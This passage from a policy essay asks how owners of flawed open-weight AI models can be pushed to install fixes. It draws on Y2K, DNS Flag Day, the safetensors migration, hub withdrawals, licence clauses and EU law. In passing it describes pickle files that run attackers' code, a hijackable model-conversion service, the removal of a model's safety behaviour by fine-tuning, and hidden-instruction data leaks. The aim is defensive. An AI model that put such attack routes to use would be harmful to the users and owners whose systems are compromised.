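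Fix on failure works only when the owner notices the fault quickly and can undo the damage. In the hospital case, nobody noticed the wrong test results for months, and the people harmed were patients. The duplicate card charges were easier to reverse, but they too fell first on customers and not on the merchants who had skipped the upgrade.

We can't tell from the evidence how much of the money was wasted. The official reports came from people who had run or overseen the effort, Thomas had led Y2K consulting for Deloitte, and Quiggin had a prediction to defend. In *Y2K*, written 25 years later, Quiggin still sees no serious evaluation, but he agrees that the work mattered where critical systems relied on correct dates. The repairs to payment, benefit and hospital systems were probably worthwhile, and much of the checking of office equipment probably was not.

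### The fixed date and the organising

Unlike Log4Shell and Heartbleed, the Year 2000 problem had a deadline that nobody could postpone and that every owner faced at the same time. A manager could work backwards from January 1, 2000 to set a budget and a schedule. An owner who did nothing could expect to find out soon after that date whether this had been a mistake, and a jury would have easily understood the mistake.

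The date alone did not make people start. Programmers had known about it for decades, yet only 8% of the British organisations in the 1995 survey had done a full audit. The card merchants had almost a year's warning, but most of them upgraded only after the card companies withheld their money.

Organising made it easier for owners to act and made inaction more visible. Shared tools and test results left each owner with less to do, and the disclosure law let companies share those results. Questions from auditors and customers gave owners a reason to start before the date was close. Published progress reports let each industry see that the others it relied on were doing their part, much like the members of Varian's weakest-link group when they choose in turn.

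It is hard to separate these effects because the organising became more intense as the date approached. GAO's report offers one rough comparison. In May 1998, President Clinton ordered an effort to protect the country's critical systems from computer attacks within five years. It took the same partnership approach as the Y2K work, but nothing would break on the final day. By mid-June 2000, only two industries had set up the centres for sharing information about threats. The Y2K Council had formed more than 25 working groups and finished its main task in less time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because protection against attackers is never complete, but it suggests that the same approach produces slower results without a date when systems will fail.

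### Models have no deadline

A flaw in an open-weight model can cause harm on any day, and an owner who has seen none so far can keep postponing the fix. Falling costs make waiting more attractive, and the owner of a fine-tuned model can reasonably expect a better patch next month and another the month after. Owners of systems affected by Y2K could also wait for cheaper tools, but they had to finish by the end of 1999.

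The developer could set a deadline by announcing when it will publish the prompts that trigger the flaw. This would put some pressure on owners who fear bad publicity, but it would also help people who want to misuse the model, and third parties could suffer if owners missed the deadline. A safer option is to announce when support for the old base model will end. That should matter to a company that expects to need later fixes, but probably not to someone who has finished with the model. A hub or hosting company can set a deadline with more serious consequences, as the card companies did.

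### When strangers bear the harm

A company with faulty payroll software could not pay its own staff, but the owner of a flawed model may lose very little. Suppose the flaw causes expected harm of 200 a year, of which 10 falls on the owner through complaints and lost customers and 190 falls on other people. Testing and installing the fix costs the owner 40, including some loss of usefulness. The fix would prevent far more harm than it costs, but the owner would be 30 worse off.

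In Kunreuther and Heal's model, two companies would both buy protection if each could count on the other to do so. Here, though, the owner has no selfish reason to install the fix even if every other owner has. Announcing that most owners have acted may still influence people who care about their reputation or want to do the right thing, but it will not give anyone else a reason to act.

This could change if the owner had to bear more of the harm, through liability or some other legal duty, or if the fix cost little enough. At a cost of 5, even this owner would install it. Adding an adapter like Li and colleagues' takes almost no time, so most of the cost comes from testing and any loss of usefulness. A developer could reduce the testing work by publishing a ready-made set of tests, including harmless requests that the patched model should still answer. Shared test methods helped Y2K owners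 in much the same way.

How much each repair achieves depends on the kind of harm. If a model accidentally recommends dangerous doses, every corrected copy protects its users. This is close to Varian's total-effort case, and fixing 60 copies out of 100 does a lot of good if the copies have similar numbers of users. But someone who wants to use the model to plan an attack can look for a copy without the fix. The outcome then depends mainly on the weakest link, although finding an unfixed copy may take time. Some owners advertise models without safeguards, so persuading the other owners is not enough to prevent this kind of misuse.

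### Which Year 2000 pressures could work again

Questions from customers are the most promising way to give owners a reason to act. A hospital that buys a medical chatbot can ask the vendor which base model it uses, whether the published fix is in place, and what the tests showed. A vendor without good answers could lose the sale, which makes part of the harm to patients its own problem. The vendor may have to put the same questions to whoever fine-tuned the model, just as Y2K suppliers questioned their own suppliers. This works only if somebody recorded which models the chatbot's model was built from, and it puts no pressure on a hobbyist who gives a model away.

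Auditors and financial regulators could put similar pressure on companies, but only over flaws that threaten the business. A bank whose lending depends on a faulty model might have to tell its investors, while a small company with a flawed support chatbot probably would not. Most makers of derivative models do not publish accounts at all.

Sector groups could work for owners who already belong to one. Hospitals or banks that use derivatives of the same base model could test a patch together and share the results, as the electricity companies did with their equipment. Fear of lawsuits might discourage them, as it discouraged companies before the 1998 law. The many individual makers on Hugging Face have no trade association, so a developer would have to work through the hub.

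Public progress reports are riskier for AI models than they were for the Year 2000 problem. Nobody was trying to exploit the two-digit year, so an industry could report that it was 40% finished without helping attackers. A public list of derivatives that still have a dangerous flaw would help people who want to misuse them. The developer could publish the overall share of fixed models and name only those that have the fix, though someone could still find the others by comparing those names with the hub's list of derivatives. The shared coordination centre that Longpre and colleagues proposed could keep the full list private and give each hub or hosting company the part it needs. It could also do some of the work that the international Year 2000 centre did for national coordinators.

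A private demonstration may persuade an owner better than a general warning. Chrysler's managers saw the doors lock at their own factory. Similarly, a developer could let a verified owner run a few of the triggering prompts on their own model, once the developer trusts the owner to keep them secret. An owner who watches the model recommend a fatal dose can see the fault directly, although somebody who removed the safeguards on purpose may regard the answer as proof that the model works. The Y2K organisers did not have this problem, because hardly anyone wanted a computer to get the date wrong.

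## Acting through package hubs, hosts and default settings

Owners who lose little by leaving a flaw unfixed may still rely on a company or project that can act for them. Most copies of a program or model pass through a few intermediaries, such as the hub people download it from, the company that hosts it, or the software that loads it.

Suppose 10,000 websites have the same flaw and ten hosting companies of equal size run 85% of them. If five of the companies install the fix, they protect 4,250 sites. Emailing all 10,000 owners would get about 1,270 more of them to act than would have anyway, if the emails worked as well as the Heartbleed notices did after eight days. The companies are also easier to find, and they employ people who can judge a technical warning. But if one large company refuses, thousands of copies can stay unfixed.

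An intermediary's options depend on its position. A hub can warn people who are about to download a flawed file, but they still have to decide what to do. It can also block the file, which prevents new downloads but leaves existing copies running. The maker of a widely used program can change a default setting, which protects every owner who installs the new version and doesn't change the setting back. A hosting company can sometimes apply the fix itself, or at least shield its customers, as Vercel did after the React flaw.

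### DNS Flag Day

In 2019 a small group of software makers and network operators got faulty servers around the world repaired by changing a default setting. The servers were part of DNS, the address system in which Dan Kaminsky had found a flaw in 2008. An authoritative server holds the addresses for particular domains, such as a bank's. A resolver, usually run by an internet provider or a company such as Google, gets addresses from authoritative servers for users.

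In 1999 engineers introduced EDNS, an extension that allows longer DNS messages and new options. An authoritative server that doesn't support EDNS should respond with an error, so that the resolver can retry without it. Some servers never responded, almost always because a firewall was discarding the requests. The resolver couldn't tell whether such a server was faulty, switched off or hard to reach. Resolver makers worked around this by making their software wait, then retry without EDNS.

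The workaround slowed DNS down and made resolver software more complicated, while the owners of the faulty servers noticed nothing because their sites still loaded. Špaček and Surý (2019), in *DNS flag days (plural!)*, point out that the burden fell on everyone else and these owners had no incentive to fix anything. The owner of an AI model whose flaw harms only other people has similarly little incentive to fix it.

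Four makers of open-source resolvers, ISC, CZ.NIC, NLnet Labs and PowerDNS, agreed to release versions without the workaround on or around February 1, 2019. SecurityWeek lists Cisco, Cloudflare, Facebook, Google and Quad9 among the supporters. A resolver without the workaround would treat a server that didn't respond as dead, and its users might be unable to reach the sites that depended on that server. The fault would then harm the owners who could fix it.

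The organisers gave talks to network operators and set up a website, DNS Flag Day, where owners could enter a domain name and get a test result and advice. According to ISC's *DNS Flag Day, was it a success?*, people tested about 4.8 million domains in January 2019 alone. Makers of firewalls and DNS products, including Juniper and Microsoft, published instructions for their customers.

Three months before the date, the organisers tested a sample of 23 million domains. They predicted that removing the workaround would break 5.68% of them, or about 1.3 million. Ten DNS providers were responsible for 85% of the predicted breakage, and two for 61%, so a few companies could prevent most of it.

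New Zealand's domain registry, InternetNZ, took advantage of this. Its *A global change set to break .nz domains* describes how staff contacted the registrars and DNS suppliers that could repair many domains at once. Banks and government agencies were among the owners at risk. Castro reports in *DNS Flag day, the aftermath* that the number of domains due to break fell from over 8,000 (1.2% of the registry) to 508 (0.07%).

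Almost nothing seemed to go wrong on DNS Flag Day. Špaček and Surý reported "No measurable problems" and silent support lines. Owners had repaired the vast majority of domains, and most of the rest were unused. This fits Google's forecast in *Google Public DNS participation in DNS Flag Day* (Dupuy, 2019) that fewer than a dozen domains with over 1,000 queries a day through its service might break.

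Part of the explanation is that most resolvers hadn't changed yet. APNIC's *Measuring the impact of DNS Flag Day* (2019) tested whether 19,272 resolvers could still get an answer from a deliberately faulty server. Before the flag day, 15% refused to work around the fault. The share reached 42% by June and 43.9% by August, mostly because Google changed its resolvers. Google had hoped to finish in a week or two but took until late April. OpenDNS, whose owner Cisco had backed the campaign, had not changed.

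Other operators kept running old software. ISC left the workaround in its older long-term versions, as its *DNS Flag Day* had announced. *Experiences with a post 2019 Flag Day Resolver* (Andrews, 2019) quotes an engineer at the telecoms company Telia, who recalled that nothing much had happened because Telia hadn't installed a version without the workaround. Most calls to its help desk came from people asking why the test had marked their domains with warnings.

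The New Zealand figures are therefore better evidence than the lack of disruption on the day. They show that owners and suppliers made repairs before the deadline, and ISC saw repairs among the million most popular sites speed up sharply in January. Resolvers changed gradually, so nobody learned what would have happened if they had all changed overnight. The gradual change was probably safer, since it gave the owners of any remaining faulty servers time to notice.

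### Replacing files that can run code

The closest precedent among AI models is the move away from pickle, the format that the programming language Python uses to save objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call almost any function on the computer that loads the file. Loading a stranger's model may therefore also run the stranger's code. Pickle spread among AI models because PyTorch, the main library for building them, used it to save files.

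In September 2022 Hugging Face released the safetensors format. A safetensors file has a header that describes the weights, followed by the weights themselves, with no place for executable instructions. The format's strict loader would have rejected the trojan that Mir2k appended to its models. Safetensors files also load faster, which mattered more to some developers than security.

Existing models still had to be converted, so Hugging Face built a bot to do it. Anyone could enter the name of a public model, and the bot would make a safetensors copy and offer it to the owner. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) covers 43,596 of these offers. Owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open, even though accepting took one click. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

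Some owners had reasons to hesitate. In the few offers that drew real discussion, developers mainly wanted to check that the converted model still worked, and some reported files that crashed or performed worse. Many other owners probably never saw the offer.

Accepting it didn't remove the old file either. In a sample of older repositories still active in 2024, 98.7% of those with a safetensors copy had kept the pickle version. Hugging Face's transformers library loads the safetensors file if there is one, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*. The leftover pickle file therefore matters less than an unrevoked certificate did after Heartbleed, although other programs may still choose the pickle file.

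Hugging Face also found a way to give users the safer file when a model's owner didn't respond or had abandoned the model years ago. SemanticDiff's *Make using safetensors files automated* reproduces a change to the transformers library for users who insist on safetensors. If the owner has no such file, the library looks for an open offer from the bot and loads the copy in it. If there is no offer, the library requests one from the conversion service.

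### PyTorch's new default

PyTorch loads the files, so it could protect people whatever the hub did. In November 2022 it gained an optional mode that blocks calls to any function outside a short approved list. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that few people used such options, because they worried that their models would stop loading.

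PyTorch made the mode its default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained in *BC-Breaking Change* that users had been seeing warnings since version 2.4. Anyone whose model needed other functions could approve them individually or switch the protection off.

A default protects people only if the makers of downstream software leave it on. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 15.4% of them, at least one model would not load under the new default. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month, so their users had a strong reason to look for a way round the default. The makers of flair, a library for analysing text, switched the protection off in their own code, and everyone who loaded a model through flair lost it without choosing to.

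The safer mode itself later needed a patch. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* describes a flaw that let a specially made file corrupt memory even with the protection on. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0, which owners had to install like any other update.

Hugging Face eventually removed the option to save models in pickle format, in version 5.0 of transformers, as *The Breaking Change* (alm0stsurely, 2026) recounts. Exports from LlamaFactory, a popular fine-tuning tool, then failed because it still tried to use the old setting, and somebody downstream had to make a small repair.

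### A conversion service that attackers could have used

In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious pickle file could take control of Hugging Face's conversion service, which had to load each file to convert it. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that an attacker could then have tampered with models during conversion or sent harmful changes to other repositories under the name of the service's bot.

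HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publishing and reported no evidence that anyone had done this. But by then the bot had made 42,657 contributions, and organisations including Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. Owners trusted the bot's proposed changes because they came from an official account. Any service that repairs thousands of models could spread damage just as widely, so it should run untrusted files in isolation and keep the credentials for publishing changes elsewhere.

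### How far the migration has come

Published adoption figures count different groups of models:

| Period | Models counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month | 44.9% contained pickle files | Kellas and colleagues |
| 2025 | All models released with weights | 6.6% used safetensors | *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | New repositories with over 1,000 downloads a month | 9.3% contained pickle files | Qin and colleagues |

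The last row comes from *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers only repositories created from July 2025 onward. The difference between 44.9% and 9.3% therefore doesn't show that pickle's overall share fell that far in about a year. More likely, makers of popular new models have mostly stopped using pickle, while many older files remain. The new repositories still contained 9,544 pickle files, some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

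The 6.6% in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* covers every model with weights, including the huge number that hardly anyone downloads, which helps explain why it looks hard to reconcile with the other rows. Also, a model without safetensors doesn't necessarily use pickle. By April 2026 safetensors was the default format on the hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

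These figures can't separate the effects of the bot, the new defaults and the faster loading. In Casey and colleagues' sample of older repositories, 95.7% of the changes that added safetensors files came from accepting the bot's offers, which means few owners converted their models themselves. For new models, the saving tools probably mattered most, because they use the safer format by default.

### Models that stayed in use after a warning

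Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for malware and shows a warning if it finds a problem. Since October 2025 it has also displayed results from the scanning service VirusTotal (2025). But a developer whose program fetches a model by name may never look at the model's page again, and so would miss any new warning there.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged. They found 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories. About 22% of the flagged models appeared at least once. On Hugging Face, 136 of them had a total of 419 declared derivatives, and 1,239 public web applications referred to flagged models.

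One flagged sentiment-classification model appeared in 449 code repositories and had 24 derivatives, only four of which had moved to safetensors. However, the most frequently mentioned model was one that Hugging Face uses for testing, so the totals overstate how many real products were involved.

The researchers then studied how programs used the models by following each flagged name through 1,156 Python files, excluding tests. They used a program to find patterns that recurred across projects. After removing duplicates, they had 195 patterns, none of which included a check of the model's origin or a step to make the file safe. Some developers had explicitly allowed code from the model's repository to run.

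This is good evidence that warnings on a hub often don't reach the code that uses the models. It is much weaker evidence about the migration to safetensors. Protect AI flags several kinds of threat, and some of its warnings may be mistaken. A reference to a model doesn't show which file the program loads, and transformers would choose a safetensors copy if the repository had one. The researchers also didn't compare different years. Their pattern search was designed to find common habits, so it could have missed a few careful projects. A company might also check models before they reach its code.

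### What intermediaries could do about a flaw in behaviour

Hugging Face could automate file conversion because it shouldn't change a model's answers, whereas a behaviour patch is meant to change them. Han and Takahashi's adapter made seven of 20 public models worse overall, so a hub that applied it to every derivative without asking the owners could harm about a third of them. There may also be no patch to apply. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found few fixes for problems in the models or data themselves in a sample of 753 developer posts about AI security.

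A hub could still put a warning on the flawed model and on every derivative that names it as a parent, and have the loading software show the same warning to developers who never visit the model's page. A bot could offer each owner a corrective adapter with test results for that model. This would take more computing than converting a file, so the hub might start with the most popular derivatives.

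It could also withdraw the model or gate it, so that people must request access before downloading it. In 2022, Hugging Face restricted access to GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive section of the forum 4chan. It then disabled downloads, but copies remained available elsewhere.

Malware is an easier case. In May 2026 Hugging Face removed a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and installed a program for stealing data. The repository had over 200,000 downloads by then, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). Hardly anyone would object to that removal, whereas people can reasonably disagree about how bad a model's answers must be before a hub withdraws it.

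Withdrawing a dataset has even less effect on the models already trained on it. In December 2023 the non-profit LAION took down LAION-5B, a collection of links to nearly six billion images, after Stanford researchers found that some links led to suspected child abuse material. LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024, but models trained on the original stayed in use. Around that time the company Runway deleted its page for one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working, and other users soon uploaded copies.

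Companies that run open-weight models for customers have more control. They could put a filter in front of a flawed model the same day and replace the model after testing a fix. Fine-tunes that customers had uploaded would need separate repairs, but the filter could cover them in the meantime.

A cloud company's model catalogue is somewhere in between. The company could stop offering the flawed version to new customers and make the corrected one the default. Customers already using the old version might depend on its exact behaviour, so the company would probably have to give them notice before switching it off.

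Local runtimes, the programs that run models on people's own computers, are in a similar position to PyTorch. A runtime could compare each file's cryptographic hash with a list of flawed models and show a warning before loading a match. But quantising or fine-tuning a model changes the hash, so somebody would have to add the derivatives to the list. A runtime could also come with a filter that is on by default. Users could turn it off or keep an old version, but many people who had no wish to misuse the model would presumably leave it on.

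These companies could also agree, as the resolver makers did, on a date after which they would stop serving copies of the flawed model that had neither a fix nor a filter. DNS owners could test their own servers on a public website, but a public test for dangerous answers would reveal the prompts that produce them. The hub would have to run the test privately and tell each owner only whether the model passed.

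### Power, mistakes and copies elsewhere

Such an agreement would let a few private companies decide what thousands of people can easily use. DNS Flag Day raised the same concern, but its organisers were enforcing a published technical standard that was 20 years old. They gave long notice, and anyone who disagreed could run a resolver with the workaround. No comparable standard exists for how a model should answer a question about medicines. Hubs could make their decisions easier to accept by publishing their criteria, giving owners time to respond and letting them appeal. A default that people can change is also easier to justify than a ban. Hugging Face has reduced its formal control of safetensors by handing the trademark and governance to the PyTorch Foundation, although Hugging Face employees still lead the work.

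Mistakes are common even when the fault is fairly well defined. Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses for pickle files, on 706 harmless models. It wrongly flagged 177, including all 21 that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. Blocking every flagged file would have needlessly removed a quarter of this sample. Their own scanner wrongly flagged only 0.7% of harmless models in a separate test, so better tools should help. Judging behaviour is harder, and Han and Takahashi's AI judges often disagreed.

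A hub could therefore block only confirmed cases and warn users about the rest. But people pay less attention to warnings if they see too many. In Qin and colleagues' survey, about a third of the 8,859 pickle files with a Hugging Face scan result were labeled "caution."

Finally, one hub can't remove copies from another. One of Mir2k's files was still on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled the original. Withdrawal does little to stop someone who wants the flawed model, but it can still prevent a lot of accidental harm, because most people download models from a few well-known places and don't look for withdrawn versions. Hubs could at least send each other the hashes of the files they withdraw and their reasons, so that an owner who moves to a different hub doesn't find the same flawed file there without a warning.

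## Licence terms and laws that require updates

A hub or hosting company can't install a fix on a copy that is on somebody else's machine, but a contract or a law could oblige the owner to install it. A few model licences have included a duty to update, but some of their successors leave it out. European law requires companies that sell software to provide updates, though this duty mostly covers security flaws and rarely applies to people who share a model for free.

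### The duty to use the latest version

In August 2022, the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion released it under the licence *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). The licence belongs to the OpenRAIL family, which lets anyone use and change a model free of charge but forbids certain uses, such as harassing people or giving medical advice. Clause 7 also requires users to "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model."

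The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, says the clause came from BigScience, the project behind the language model BLOOM. If a model had a critical failure that could cause unforeseen harm, BigScience wanted owners to have to try to switch to a version without it. But the clause doesn't mention failures, and some people read it as requiring them to pay for every new version, even a worse one. A later licence, OpenRAIL++-M, therefore dropped the duty.

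Google's Gemma models had a similar clause when they came out in February 2024. Willison (2024) objected that people run their own models partly to avoid updates that break carefully tested prompts. By April 1, 2024, less than six weeks later, Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* no longer included the duty to update and said only that Google may update Gemma from time to time. The current version, last modified on April 1, 2026, has the same sentence and covers the older Gemma models. Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 use Apache 2.0, as Willison noted in June 2026. This standard open-source licence contains no duty to update.

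Even the 2022 clause may require little from the owner of a derivative. It refers to the latest version of "the Model", which the licence defines separately from "Derivatives of the Model". An owner could also argue that repeating a whole fine-tune goes beyond reasonable efforts. Adding a ready-made adapter would be much easier, but an adapter is arguably not a new version of the model.

### How the terms get lost

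Suppose Ana fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and Ben merges her model with another. Under clause 4, Ana has to include the original use restrictions in her own licence and give Ben a copy of the original licence. She can otherwise choose her own terms, so she may leave out the duty to update. The developer of the base model therefore can't count on Ben being bound by that duty, let alone anyone who downloads his merged model.

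Many people also drop terms they were supposed to keep. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of 1.6 million models with those of 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the cases where developers put a model into an application, they removed restrictive terms by choosing a more permissive licence. The researchers' prototype tool could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts they found in applications, so much of the problem may be carelessness.

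Licences also change from a model to its derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found 162 types of licence on Hugging Face and a general drift from commercial licences towards more open ones. It also found that derivatives tended to drop certain licences, including Gemma's. If a third of makers dropped a licence term at each generation, about 30% of third-generation derivatives would still have it (0.67³ ≈ 0.30).

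Normally, only the developer who issued the licence can enforce it, but the licence's legal basis is uncertain. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that copyright requires a human author, so it may not protect weights that a computer produced in training. No court has settled the question. Without copyright, the developer would have to rely mainly on contract law, and Ben may never have agreed to a contract.

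If an owner breaks Google's terms, Google can end the agreement, and the owner must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives. The 2022 OpenRAIL licence has no clause for ending the agreement or deleting copies when an owner fails to update. Both licences let the licensor restrict use remotely if an owner breaks the terms, but this is hard to do when the model is a file on the owner's own computer.

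The RAIL Initiative advises developers to contact the user first, then ask the hub to remove the model, and go to court only in exceptional cases. Its examples are hypothetical, and all of them concern restrictions on use, not updates. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* concludes from the drift in licences that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. An update clause is therefore most useful as a reason for a hub to act, provided that the derivative's maker kept the clause.

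### When the AI Act treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually whoever develops the model and first supplies it in the EU under their own name. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models under a genuinely open licence are exempt from most of the documentation.

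The Act places extra duties on providers of the most powerful models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must keep assessing and reducing that risk for as long as the model is in use, and must report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures. These duties apply even if the model has an open licence. If such a model had a dangerous flaw, its developer might well have to produce a fix, but wouldn't clearly have to repair other people's derivatives.

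The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the maker of one of those derivatives as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so an owner can just compare the amounts of data. If the base model was trained on 9 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 3 trillion. A small firm that fine-tunes on 50 million tokens would need 60,000 times as much data to reach it.

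If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold. Modifiers who cross it have to document only their own changes, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case they also take on the additional duties.

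The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of danger, though. Researchers made ChatGPT unsafe with about 100 training examples, which takes far less computing than any such threshold. The guidelines call the one-third test "indicative", which leaves room to treat a small but dangerous change as significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible and says modifiers become providers when they exceed one third. It also says that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, but providers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

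The AI Act has other rules for complete AI systems, such as chatbots. The strictest apply to "high-risk" uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. A company that fine-tunes a general model for such a use may become the provider of a high-risk system, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which EUR-Lex lists as in force, has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices.

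The same law added a ban that took effect on December 2, 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the ban covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies even to a system with another purpose if its provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. If the developer of an image model published a fix that stopped it from producing such images, a company that sold a derivative without the fix or an equivalent safeguard would struggle to argue that its measures were reasonable.

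### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which also requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM, deals with updates more directly. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to tell a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). These duties extend to products already on sale. Garberding (2026), in *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?*, gives the deadlines as 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for details, and between 14 days and a month for a final report.

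The main duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to fix security flaws without delay, provide the updates free and tell users about them. They must normally do this for at least five years, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of guidance that the Commission adopted in July. Anyone who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer. Whether a change is substantial depends on its effect on the product's purpose, security risk or compliance with the rules, not on a computing threshold.

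The Act treats open-source software more lightly. An individual who gives it away is outside the Act. An organisation that supports open-source software intended for commercial use over a long period may be a "steward", with fewer duties than a manufacturer. Stewards must still report exploited flaws, according to TechTarget. Under the Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, merely hosting software on an open repository doesn't make it the host's product, which should protect a hub such as Hugging Face.

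It is less clear how any of this applies to model weights. The Act defines open-source software by its openly shared source code, while weights are numbers produced by training. The Commission has left open how the Act relates to the AI Act and may address this in later guidance. Garberding ends the talk by asking whether the model's developer, the fine-tuner or the company that uses the result should be responsible.

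The Act also covers only cybersecurity. It would probably cover a flaw that let an attacker hide instructions in a document and make a chatbot reveal customers' data, but probably not one that led the chatbot to give dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question.

### Liability for a missing update

The new Product Liability Directive can make a manufacturer pay when somebody gets hurt, though it doesn't order anyone to update. An injured person has to show that a defective product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to the Cyber Resilience Act, a lack of security updates can trigger this liability. The directive's own wording is broader, referring to updates needed to keep software safe.

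The directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, so no court has yet applied it to a missing model fix. It excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Judges may have to decide whether harmful advice from a chatbot is a defect in the software or merely bad information.

Liability could still give an owner a reason to install a fix when the model mainly harms other people. In the earlier example, a fix cost the owner 40 and prevented harm of 200, of which only 10 fell on the owner. If the owner also expected to pay for more than 30 of the remaining 190, installing the fix would cost less than going without it.

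### A small firm and a hobbyist

Imagine that in January 2027 a five-person firm in Dublin starts selling a chatbot that advises people on household repairs. The firm made it by fine-tuning an open-weight model on 50 million tokens of manuals. The base model was trained on 9 trillion tokens and doesn't pose systemic risk. In March, the base model's developer announces that the model sometimes recommends mixing cleaning products that give off toxic gas when combined, and publishes a corrective adapter. A hobbyist has shared the same fine-tune on Hugging Face for free.

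| Instrument | The firm | The hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 OpenRAIL licence | Reasonable efforts to use the latest version | The same |
| Current Gemma terms or Apache 2.0 | No duty to update | No duty to update |
| AI Act | Must tell users that they are talking to an AI, but need not install the fix | No duty to install the fix |
| Cyber Resilience Act, if customers download the chatbot | Must report exploited security flaws, and provide security updates from December 2027 | No duty |
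| Cyber Resilience Act, if the chatbot runs on the firm's servers | Normally no duty | No duty |
| Product Liability Directive | May have to compensate injured people | No liability if the sharing is non-commercial |

Only the OpenRAIL licence comes close to requiring the firm to install this particular fix, and the firm could dispute even that. Under the AI Act, the firm is not the provider of the model, and household repair advice is not normally a high-risk use. The Cyber Resilience Act would matter if the flaw let an attacker steal data, but this flaw concerns advice about cleaning products.

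The firm's best reason to act is the risk of a claim. If a customer inhaled the gas in April, the firm would have to explain why it was still selling the faulty chatbot a month after the warning. It should test the adapter promptly and keep the results. If the adapter made the chatbot refuse ordinary questions about cleaning, the firm could use a filter instead. A filter might also protect customers during the tests.

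The hobbyist could leave the model online unchanged, subject to the licence and the hub's own rules. Orrick's summary suggests that a simple donation link would not change this under the Cyber Resilience Act. The hobbyist could count as a manufacturer, however, by charging for the model or by requiring users' personal data for most purposes other than security. A company that built a product on the model would be responsible for checking the components it used. The law would then apply to the flaw in the company's product, while the free copy could stay as it was.

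### Would a duty to update discourage open release?

Hobbyists who share fine-tunes may not have the time or computing power to keep up with every fix to the base model. If a missed update could lead to a claim for damages, their safest choice would be to publish nothing. The base model's developer would face a greater risk, because it can't recall the weights or inspect private derivatives. A duty to get every derivative repaired would give it a strong reason to offer its next model only through a paid service.

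Compulsory updates can also do harm, because a patch such as Han and Takahashi's adapter makes some derivatives worse. The RAIL Initiative warns that when a popular project moves from a permissive licence to OpenRAIL, some users may stay on an older version. If a safety fix were released only under the new licence, those users would not get it.

The usual reply is that the duty can fall on those who earn money from a model. A firm that sells a chatbot can include the cost of testing fixes in its price, and its customers can't repair the model themselves. EU law already takes roughly this approach by exempting much non-commercial sharing. The duty could also cover only serious flaws, as BigScience intended, and let owners choose between corrected weights, an adapter and a filter. Lawmakers could protect people who share test results in good faith, as the 1998 US law did for the Year 2000 problem.

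There is little evidence that update duties deter people from releasing models. Users complained about the clauses, and Google dropped its own, but nobody appears to have measured whether fewer people published models because of them. Stable Diffusion spread widely despite its update clause, but people may simply have ignored the clause, so this is weak evidence about the effect of an enforced duty.

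A developer who brought the clause back might lose the AI Act's open-source exemption. The Commission accepts licences that require attribution or the same terms for derivatives, and ones that place proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. A duty to install updates doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

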